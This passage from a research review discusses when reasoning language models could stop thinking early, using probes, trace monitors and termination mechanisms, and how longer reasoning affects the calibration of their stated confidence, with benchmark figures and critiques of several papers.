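They compared the probe with provisional answers and with a monitor, a separate language model that read the unfinished trace and predicted which option the model would choose. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the provisional answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the monitor did so only later in the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates.

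Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU-Redux largely performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if working out an answer when it is already confident in one. They call the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond more genuine, because the text and the internal answer develop together. They measure this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improve. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss, at 0.435 and 0.227. How difficult the questions are for the particular model seems to matter, since the probe predicted the final answer much less well at the start of the trace in small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

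The word "performative" may be too strong. The monitor had instructions not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned toward an option. It therefore detected when the model revealed a preference, but a trace can contain useful reasoning before that. A model that leans toward an option from the start and then examines the other three produces reasons for its choice, even if the choice never changes.

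Some later steps do change the answer. In one question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's confidence reached 90% for the answer that Python 2 would give. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned a difference between the versions, and its answer changed. A rule that stops reasoning at 90% confidence could have ended it before this correction.

Boppana and colleagues also counted backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They found 0.020 such events per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90%, compared with 0.045 in other traces, and took this as evidence that the events usually reflect real uncertainty. But the events still occurred in confident traces at nearly half the rate of the others, and tests of whether individual events came just before or after a jump in the probe's confidence gave mixed results.

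For early stopping, the software returns the probe's own prediction as soon as it is confident enough. The results for DeepSeek-R1 were:

| Benchmark | Confidence threshold | Accuracy kept, relative to full reasoning | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 95% | 97% | 68% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 97% | 50% |

A model with 90% accuracy that kept 97% of it would fall to about 87%. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", but doesn't state the thresholds. The probe used on GPQA-Diamond was trained only on MMLU-Redux, so this is a real test of transfer, although both benchmarks have the same four-option format. The probe could not itself supply the answer to a free-form question.

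### Detecting that the answer has appeared

TERMINATOR's training labels change from 0 to 1 at the point where a trace first derives the model's final answer. Mentioning the answer isn't enough, because a number like 42 can also appear in an intermediate step. Nagle and colleagues used another reasoning model to find these points. They checked 30 of them by hand and found that the trace had derived the answer before the marked point in 29.

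The probe is much larger than the others. It is a copy of the model's last layer plus a classifier, so it can use the whole trace up to the current token. It makes a prediction after every token, and TERMINATOR ends the trace when most of the last ten predictions are to stop. Running the probe slowed Qwen3-8B's generation by about 11%, but average time per question on MATH-500 still fell from 33 to 14 seconds because the traces were much shorter.

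| Benchmark | Full reasoning | TERMINATOR | Average share of each trace used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1% | 90.7% | 45% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.9% | 95.7% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 69.4% | 71% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 55.7% | 86% |

On MATH-500 and HumanEval, the predicted probability usually jumps when the answer appears. Nagle and colleagues found no sharp transition on AIME 2025 and GPQA, and they conclude that good stopping points are difficult to identify on very hard tasks. On AIME 2025, the answer arrived in the last fifth of the trace in 34% of cases, and in those cases the typical stop came too early. On GPQA, the typical stop came late, often by a wide margin, so the rule saved few tokens.

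The training data may contribute to this weakness. The labelling process failed on about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's traces. Those traces had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the rest, so the training data included fewer of the long traces that hard problems produce.

Nagle and colleagues also tried a version that made predictions only at paragraph breaks. Average accuracy dropped from 77.9% to 61.9%, which they attribute to the coarser checkpoints. But they kept the same threshold for both versions, and this one used only 24% of each trace, compared with 68% for the other, so a stricter threshold might have recovered much of the loss.

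### How a model ends its own trace

Without any of these rules, the model has to produce the end-of-thinking marker itself. One forum post traces how Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, produces the marker on GSM8K, and calls the parts responsible the termination circuit. A single block in layer 27 of 28 contributes about 40% of the marker's score, and the eight largest contributors account for 71%. With the top four blocks disabled, the model wrote coherent text but could not stop.

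In the most informative experiment, the author inserted a sentence stating the final answer into the middle of a trace. When the provisional answer had already settled on the correct value, the marker became the most likely next token in 94% of traces. This fell to 8% when the sentence gave a different number, and to 16% when the correct sentence was inserted before the provisional answer had settled. The author concludes that the model stops when it has just stated an answer that matches the one it has computed internally.

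If this is right, the model can keep reasoning long after it settles on an answer because it has not yet stated that answer as final. This would also explain why a passing mention of the answer often fails to end a trace. All the traces in this experiment reached correct answers, so the results do not show whether the model would stop as readily after settling on a wrong one. The post is unreviewed, and its detailed evidence comes from this model, although it reports the same pattern in two larger ones.

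Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, approached the question by searching through many possible traces. Where ordinary sampling follows a single trace, their search keeps several partial traces, or paths, and ranks them by the average log-probability of all their tokens:

$$\Phi_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

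On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with ordinary sampling, using 3,419 tokens per response. With a search that ranked four paths by $\Phi$, it got 92% right, using 2,609 tokens per response. When the search ranked paths only by their newest token, accuracy was 79%. The 2,609 tokens include only the path the search returned, so the search took more computation than ordinary sampling even though its responses were shorter.

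As the search widened, the marker consistently ranked first among the candidate tokens when it appeared on a path selected by $\Phi$. Huang and colleagues conclude that models "implicitly know the appropriate time to stop thinking" and that ordinary sampling hides this ability. They add that the marker's own probability may be fairly low. A path can still rank highly in that case because $\Phi$ averages over all its tokens. For example, if the first 99 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.10, adding a marker with a probability of only 5% lowers the average to −0.13. A path that starts with an average of −0.20 stays at about −0.20 after a token with a probability of 90%, so the first path ranks higher.

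This can only happen between different paths. Two continuations of the same path share all their earlier tokens, so $\Phi$ ranks them in the order of their next-token probabilities. If the marker ranks first on a path, it is also the most likely next token there, and ordinary sampling would often choose it. Ordinary sampling misses the path itself. The experiment therefore shows that the model gives high probability to some short, accurate traces, but not that a typical long trace contains a stop signal that the software ignores.

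Huang and colleagues developed this search into a method called SAGE, which extends the paths by whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. They also mix traces found by SAGE with ordinary samples in reinforcement learning, to teach the model to write the shorter traces without a search (for other training methods, see "Training models to stop and to report confidence"). They report higher accuracy and shorter outputs on six mathematics benchmarks.

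### Whether models know when they are done

The titles of two of these papers describe models as knowing about their own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' evidence is that a probe can predict correctness, but the probe might be detecting something else, such as how easy the question is.

Suppose half the candidate answers come from easy questions, where 95% are right, and half come from hard questions, where 35% are right. A probe that detected only question difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 on MATH. It could also beat a rule that stops after a fixed number of candidates, because it would stop early on easy questions and let the hard ones run. But it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one in the same trace. LYNX's score of 0.84 on the robe problem, before the model had done any arithmetic, could also reflect how easy the question was.

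Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also applied probes at earlier points before a candidate answer, and the probes' accuracy rose noticeably just before the model wrote the answer, even though the question was no easier. A more direct test would compare the probes' scores for right and wrong candidates within the same trace.

Even if the activations contain a signal of correctness, the model may not use it. The probe learned from an answer key which patterns go with right answers, but the model's later layers may not respond to those patterns.

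Models continue reasoning after the probe has become confident, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they fail to use the signal efficiently. But a model could use the signal fully and still continue at 90% confidence. If its training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length, even a small chance of catching a mistake makes further checking worthwhile.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and observe the effect. Boppana and colleagues' provisional answers are partial evidence, since they show that the model can act on its early answer when the software forces it to. The insertion experiment on Qwen3-1.7B provides stronger evidence, because changing the stated number usually kept the model from stopping. That suggests the model compares what it has written with what it has computed, which is a much narrower ability than recognizing that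 the answer is right. The same author also looked for a single direction in the activations that would make the model stop earlier. The best one had only about 20% of the effect of copying in the full internal state from the real stopping point.

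## What more reasoning does to calibration

Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason with models that don't, and concluded that reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. Mei and colleagues raised the effort level of models that already reason, and concluded that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Other experiments raise a token budget from zero or push a model to continue after it has tried to stop. More reasoning usually also changes the accuracy of a model's answers, which can change its calibration score even if the model gets no better at recognizing its mistakes.

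### How accuracy alone moves the scores

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.95 for every answer. It gets 70% of the questions right with a little reasoning and 90% with more.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

ECE falls by four fifths and the Brier score by two thirds, but the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Of the three metrics, only AUROC shows this. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. If its confidence doesn't change, ECE therefore falls by exactly as much as accuracy rises.

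On multiple-choice questions, accuracy affects AUROC as well. Althoubi considers a model with accuracy $a$ on questions where a random guess is right with probability $g$. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, it knows a share

$$K=\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

of them. No confidence signal based on the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

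$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,g}{a}$$

The first term covers correct answers that the model produced without guessing, and the second covers lucky guesses, which rank above a wrong answer only half the time. With four options, the maximum AUROC is 0.75 at 40% accuracy and 0.93 at 70%. A model that learns more answers can therefore gain AUROC without getting better at judging its answers.

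### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with non-reasoning models from the same four families. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, on which reasoning hardly changes accuracy. The other four are the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two hard multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave every model the same instructions to work out an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and choose one of ten confidence levels.

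The results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which share a base model, were:

| Questions | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 48.5% → 59.2% | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other | 33.3% → 40.1% | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
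| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.9% → 78.5% | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 56.0% → 64.6% | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.636 → 0.654 |

On SuperGPQA's mathematics questions, accuracy rose by 10.7 points and ECE fell by 11.5, so higher accuracy could explain nearly all of the improvement. It can't explain the improvement on the two factual sets. ECE fell by two thirds on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose by less than a point, and it also fell on NonambigQA, where accuracy dropped. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the 85% or 95% confidence bin, while R1-Distill spread its answers more widely but rarely used bins below 55%.

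On TriviaQA, reasoning mostly improves the overall level of confidence, with little change in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the test on five resampled sets of questions, average ECE fell from 0.100 without reasoning to 0.051 with it. AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.789, a difference smaller than the variation between the sets.

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning improved calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons across all the models. In the three exceptions, reasoning lowered AUROC. If ECE counts too, R1-Distill on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions is a fourth exception. More seriously, the preprint's main tables give QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode identical scores, to three decimal places, on all six question sets. Two different models are unlikely to match on every figure, so one set of scores is probably a copying error, which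 leaves six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

In most of these pairs, the two models were trained separately, so the comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that training for reasoning shifts confidence differently depending on the training method. *Thinking Out Loud*, by Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, reports that reinforcement learning and training on reasoning traces can both improve the calibration of stated confidence.

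Qwen3 avoids this problem because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. Yoon and colleagues report its results separately for a version of the test where models chose a phrase such as "Highly likely" without a number. Thinking lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose by 0.11 on both, and accuracy rose by 2.5 and 0.6 points. For this model, at least, the reasoning itself seems to improve calibration.

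The improvement in ECE depends on how the model expresses its confidence. When the models wrote a plain number instead of choosing a level, reasoning still raised AUROC in all eight comparisons (four pairs of models on two sets of questions). But on NonambigQA, ECE was higher with reasoning in three of the four pairs. Two of these increases were tiny, but the GLM pair's ECE rose from 0.217 to 0.306. The improvement in ranking (AUROC) is therefore more robust than the improvement in ECE, even though the headline ECE figures are more dramatic.

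A model can also produce well-calibrated confidence without insight into its own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) observes that reasoning models solve the problem when researchers ask for their confidence. Their confidence then reflects how that attempt went. That confidence helps someone decide whether to rely on the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model knows what it can and can't do.

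### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. In his experiments, a model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later it sees the answer again, along with the trace if there is one, and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measures how well the confidence rating predicts each outcome and takes the difference:

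$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

He tested four reasoning models on four benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 combinations, confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference of 0.16. The median difference for four models without reasoning was 0.13, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Only Qwen3-235B ran both with and without reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the results don't suggest that reasoning makes stated confidence a purer estimate of correctness.

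A positive difference could arise trivially. If a model committed whenever its confidence was above 0.7, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly, even if it predicted correctness poorly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for in the models without reasoning. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because by the time they write the answer, its token probability is often close to 1 and carries little information.

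Kumaran also trained probes on the hidden states of Gemma 4, an open Google model, with thinking off. Immediately after the model answered, before it had been told that it would have to make a decision, a probe could predict that decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but the answer's correctness with only 0.66. Stated confidence does contain information about correctness, but a large part of it seems to reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

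### Which parts of a trace improve calibration

Yoon and colleagues attribute the benefit to "slow thinking", by which they mean exploring alternatives, checking and backtracking. In one example, R1-Distill is asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. Its provisional answer throughout the trace is Cleisthenes, which is correct. Its confidence rises when it recalls that Cleisthenes created the council, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rejects him.

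To see whether such adjustments help on average, the researchers cut traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before thinking is normally about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterward is about the particular answer it gave. Collecting a provisional answer at every cut avoids mixing the two. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily along the trace. The models without reasoning usually showed no significant trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before they had written anything.

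The researchers then had GPT-4.1 remove different kinds of material from R1-Distill's traces and gave the edited traces back to the model:

| Trace | TriviaQA: ECE, AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042, 0.782 | 0.195, 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063, 0.763 | 0.187, 0.718 |
| Without expressions of uncertainty | 0.109, 0.837 | 0.262, 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161, 0.734 | 0.341, 0.728 |
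| No trace | 0.150, 0.689 | 0.359, 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the trace hurt calibration the most, although accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On TriviaQA, the resulting trace gave a slightly worse ECE than no trace at all, because it contained only arguments for the model's answer and nothing to lower its confidence.

But these edits removed all the expressions of doubt along with the alternative answers. One original trace suggests that the Order of the Elephant is Danish, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and includes several statements of uncertainty. The edited version states only that the order is associated with Denmark and concludes that it is Danish. On TriviaQA, removing just the expressions of doubt raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.109, while the full edits raised it to 0.161, so the missing doubt may account for more than half of the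 full increase.

AUROC rose when the expressions of uncertainty were removed. On TriviaQA, the model then reported almost nothing but 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to having just two levels. However, merging confidence levels can only raise AUROC if the merged levels ranked answers worse than chance. The two levels must have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original ratings did. Phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" seem to lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which improves an overconfident model's ECE but makes its confidence less useful for telling them apart.

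*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) supports this reading. It compares traces on the same question and finds that acknowledging uncertainty barely predicts whether a thinking model's answer is right. Self-correction is a better predictor, and it is a stronger one in thinking models than in ordinary models.

Models without reasoning training can benefit as well. When Yoon and colleagues showed GLM-4 three examples of R1-Distill's slow thinking, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE improved less. The examples may have taught the models to hedge as well as to consider alternatives, but hedging alone would probably not improve AUROC.

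### Higher effort levels

Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models were usually more than 85% confident, even in wrong answers. Across five benchmarks, calibration error fell almost in a straight line as accuracy rose for three of the models. The correlation was close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini and reached −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A model that reports the same high confidence everywhere would produce this pattern. The correlation was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.69. Each of these correlations is based on only five points.

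For the effort comparison, Mei and colleagues used o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, and gave Claude thinking budgets of roughly matching size. The other two models did not support a usable setting. Averaged over the two models, the results varied by benchmark:

- On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several implicit steps, neither changed much.
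- On SimpleQA, which asks for hard-to-recall facts, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose by considerably more.

Overall, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration, which seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". Mei and colleagues base the claim on two further analyses.

In the first, they pooled all the benchmarks and sorted the answers by confidence. At higher effort, more answers had confidence between 85% and 100%, and those between 90% and 95% were correct less often. A well-calibrated model could also put more answers between 90% and 95%, but it would still get about 90% to 95% of them right. This is good evidence that overconfidence grows in the answers users are most likely to trust.

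The second analysis covers only questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero by construction, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. A perfectly calibrated reasoner would show a rise too, because the questions it still gets wrong after more reasoning are those where the evidence was misleading. In the earlier example, the reasoner checks answer A, which has a probability of 0.6, and B is the only alternative. If A is wrong and fails the check, the reasoner switches to B and gets the question right. The only questions it gets wrong both before and after the check are those where a wrong A passed, and on these its confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.77.

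Both models date from early 2025, and developers have released several generations since. o3-mini and Claude responded differently to higher effort, so newer models may respond differently too.

### A second, critical pass

Mei and colleagues also used extra computation on the confidence estimate alone. A fresh copy of the model received the question, the answer and the trace, and gave a new confidence rating. It could not change the answer, so accuracy stayed fixed and any change in ECE came from the new confidence ratings.

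The researchers tried three prompts. A neutral one asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, a critical one asked it to find flaws in the trace, and a third was also critical but withheld the original rating. Averaged across GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse, while the critical prompts improved it. The largest improvement was on SimpleQA, where the models had been most overconfident. On StrategyQA, the prompt that withheld the rating made calibration slightly worse.

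DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. The reason is unclear, but Claude may have looked for flaws, found none it considered serious, and taken this as support for the answer.

Asking a model to find flaws may lower every confidence rating, which would reduce overconfidence without improving the ranking of answers. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether the second pass detected any mistakes.

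### A thinking budget from zero to the maximum

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They removed the scientists' confidence labels, which range from low to very high, from 300 statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked the model to predict each label. In a second test, the model predicted how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had rated the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

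| Thinking budget | Accuracy, climate statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

The early gain is only ten statements, too few to mean much. The drop from 45.0% to 35.7% is 28 statements, so it is more likely to be real, but it compares the best and worst points on a curve. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think, and was 62.2% at the largest budget.

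Lacombe and colleagues converted the labels to numbers from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and measured overconfidence by how far the model's average exceeded the experts' average. On the climate statements, overconfidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. The researchers conclude that overconfidence keeps growing with longer thinking, but these budgets are small for a reasoning model, and the researchers report no figures for larger ones.

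More importantly, the experiment doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers. An answer of "very high" is a prediction that climate scientists are very sure of the statement, and the model could be quite unsure of that prediction. A model that leans toward "very high" misjudges the scientific evidence, but it may still give an accurate probability that its prediction is right. The results therefore show that thinking pushed the model toward stronger claims about the world, which is a different kind of overconfidence from the overconfidence gap.

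Access to a search engine raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%, far more than any thinking budget did. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that the model lacked information, not reasoning ability. But the IPCC reports are online, so the search may often have returned the missing label itself.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also attribute overconfidence to longer budgets (see "Why confidence can rise faster than accuracy").

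### Reasoning past the natural end

A model has usually settled on an answer by the time it stops, so forcing it to continue may have a different effect from giving it a larger budget that it need not use. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished traces and had the models continue for further rounds. On NonambigQA, this did not reliably improve Brier scores. Calibration improves steadily along natural traces up to the point where the model stops, but the trend doesn't simply continue beyond it. They suggest that the quality of the slow thinking matters more than its quantity.

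*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) finds that repeated prompts to wait and think raise accuracy at first and then lower it. It argues that even the early gains are often an illusion, because the extra thinking mostly makes the model's answers more varied.

More varied answers could raise accuracy without better reasoning. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in every sample. If further thinking varies its answers so that 20% are right, accuracy on that question rises from 0 to 20%, though the model has no better grounds for any of them. On a question it always got right, the same variation would lower accuracy. The paper recommends using the computation for several separate traces and taking a majority vote. Its experiments cover only mid-sized models and don't measure calibration. But if accuracy falls while confidence holds steady, the overconfidence gap must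 widen.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in how much reasoning their baselines include. Adding reasoning where there was none can make a model consider alternatives for the first time, while moving from low to high effort extends a trace that already contains some reasoning.

The published figures allow a rough test of this idea. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, the change in its mean confidence equals the change in ECE plus the change in accuracy. The table shows this calculation for Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill, and for Mei and colleagues' GPQA average, treating their percentages as percentage points.

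| Comparison | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning → reasoning, TriviaQA | +0.9 | −8.7 | −7.8 |
| No reasoning → reasoning, NonambigQA | −2.6 | −10.2 | −12.8 |
| No reasoning → reasoning, SuperGPQA, mathematics | +10.7 | −11.5 | −0.8 |
| No reasoning → reasoning, SuperGPQA, other | +6.8 | −18.6 | −11.8 |
| No reasoning → reasoning, MMLU-Pro, other | +8.6 | −19.1 | −10.5 |
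| Low → high effort, GPQA | +10.8 | −5.5 | +5.3 |

Reasoning made the model less confident in four of the five comparisons and left its confidence about the same in the fifth. Higher effort made models more confident, and calibration on GPQA improved only because accuracy rose faster than confidence. The table omits MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions because ECE was about 0.1 for both models and either could have been underconfident. The last row also comes from different models, asked in a different way, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

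If higher effort tends to raise confidence, calibration depends on whether accuracy can keep up. On GPQA it could, because more reasoning solves more science problems. SimpleQA tests factual recall, which more reasoning does little to improve, so accuracy hardly moved and the added confidence had no basis. On easy benchmarks, overconfidence can only be slight. A model that is 98% accurate and reports complete certainty has an ECE of only 0.02.

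The type of question can't be the whole explanation, since reasoning also improved calibration on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which test recall too. How the models were asked for their confidence may explain some of the rest. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number, reasoning's advantage in ECE disappeared for most models on NonambigQA, where only about half the answers were right.

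The same reasoning can affect other confidence signals differently. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that accept images as well as text, found that reasoning usually made answer probabilities less well calibrated but made agreement among samples better calibrated. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and found that agreement ranked answers slightly better with thinking off. The sections "Why confidence can rise faster than accuracy" and "Stopping when answers are sampled repeatedly" cover these two signals.

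Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with about 32 billion parameters or from commercial models of early and mid-2025. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but the trend comes from a few open model families. Kumaran tested more recent reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but did not vary how long they reasoned.

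### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no correct answer because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. The model should decline to answer them, and any confidence in a specific answer is overconfidence. More reasoning could help the model notice the problem, but it could also give the model more chances to invent the missing information.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) measures how often models recognize an indeterminate question under five prompts that ask for increasing amounts of reasoning. A control set contains questions without this kind of uncertainty. Recognition fell at every step:

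| Prompt | Indeterminate questions recognized |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Shortest reasoning | 66.5% |
| Second level | 64.7% |
| Third level | 64.4% |
| Longest reasoning | 62.1% |

The loss from reasoning was under two points on the control questions, so the prompts did not simply make the models worse at everything. About 70% of the decline came with the first step, from a direct answer to short reasoning. Going from the shortest to the longest reasoning added only 4.4 points to the decline, so in this experiment, whether the model reasoned at all mattered more than how long it reasoned.

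*TRAPSBench* (2026), which uses unanswerable questions about videos, concludes that the effect of thinking depends on how developers trained the model to reason. In one pair of models, the thinking version declined these questions more often than the non-thinking version, by 4 to 13 percentage points. Thinking made Qwen3-VL decline less often. Lowering the reasoning budget of a third model hardly changed its calibration.

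It also examined about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of these answers described something that was not in the video. A model that invents an observation can reason correctly from it and reach a confident answer, and checking the later steps won't reveal the mistake.

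## Why confidence can rise faster than accuracy

Even a well-calibrated model becomes more confident as it reasons, because reasoning makes its answers more accurate. But a model's confidence may rise faster than its accuracy if it treats its own text as evidence, commits to an answer too early, or counts one check several times. Irrelevant text in the prompt can also make it more confident.

### More confidence in the same answer

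*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the MMLU questions twice, first telling them to answer directly and then telling them to reason in at least three steps before answering. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and none had reasoning training. The paper measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the letter of its chosen option.

Reasoning raised average confidence in all seven models, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. That difference is weaker evidence of a fault than it sounds, because confidence in right answers starts closer to 1 and has less room to rise. If reasoning halved the gap between confidence and 1 for every answer, confidence in a right answer might rise from 0.90 to 0.95, while confidence in a wrong one rose from 0.60 to 0.80.

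A better comparison covers only the questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these is the same either way, so any change in ECE comes from confidence. With reasoning, ECE rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

If a reasoner were perfectly calibrated overall, further thinking would improve its calibration on the answers it kept. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the reasoner keeps A only if A passes the check, and A is right in 77% of those cases. The initial confidence of 0.60 was therefore too low for those cases, and the later 0.77 is correct. Sound updating on evidence can't explain why the models' calibration got worse on the answers they kept.

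Across all questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose for five models but fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, presumably because reasoning also corrected some of their mistakes. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely improved accuracy and often lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

### Conditioning on the model's own text

When a model reasons before answering, it predicts its answer from both the question and its reasoning. If the reasoning leads to option C, the letter C becomes easy to predict, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Fu and colleagues suggest that this explains their results. *The Cost of Reasoning* calls it "implicit answer conditioning" and tests it on models that accept images.

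In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. The researchers took the model's final answer $\hat a$ and went back through the trace. After each token $t$, they inserted the marker that opens the answer and computed how much the probability of $\hat a$ had risen since the start:

$$\Delta(t)=P(\hat a\mid x,r_{\le t})-P(\hat a\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, and $r_{\le t}$ is the trace up to token $t$. On average, the probability rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

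Even a perfectly calibrated reasoner can produce this result, because the method tracks the probability of the model's final answer, which will usually have risen during reasoning. In the example with A and B, the reasoner's confidence in its final answer rises by an average of 0.24 when that answer is right and 0.23 when it is wrong. To tell whether a rise is justified, we need to know whether the final confidence matches accuracy and tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

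By those measures, reasoning did make the answer probabilities less reliable. Their ECE rose in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, it rose from 0.047 to 0.200 while accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.6%.

The study uses the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. The ratio is 1 if rejecting the least confident answers removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it works no better than rejecting answers at random. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about MathVista questions, its accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22. A version of the model trained to reason reached 80.3% accuracy and a ratio of 0.01, so its answer probabilities were almost useless for spotting mistakes.

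The researchers found that longer traces were associated with lower confidence, even after controlling for correctness, and concluded that length doesn't cause the inflated confidence. But they compared traces from different questions, and harder questions get longer traces, so the comparison can't show how confidence changes as a particular trace gets longer.

### Answers that leak into the trace

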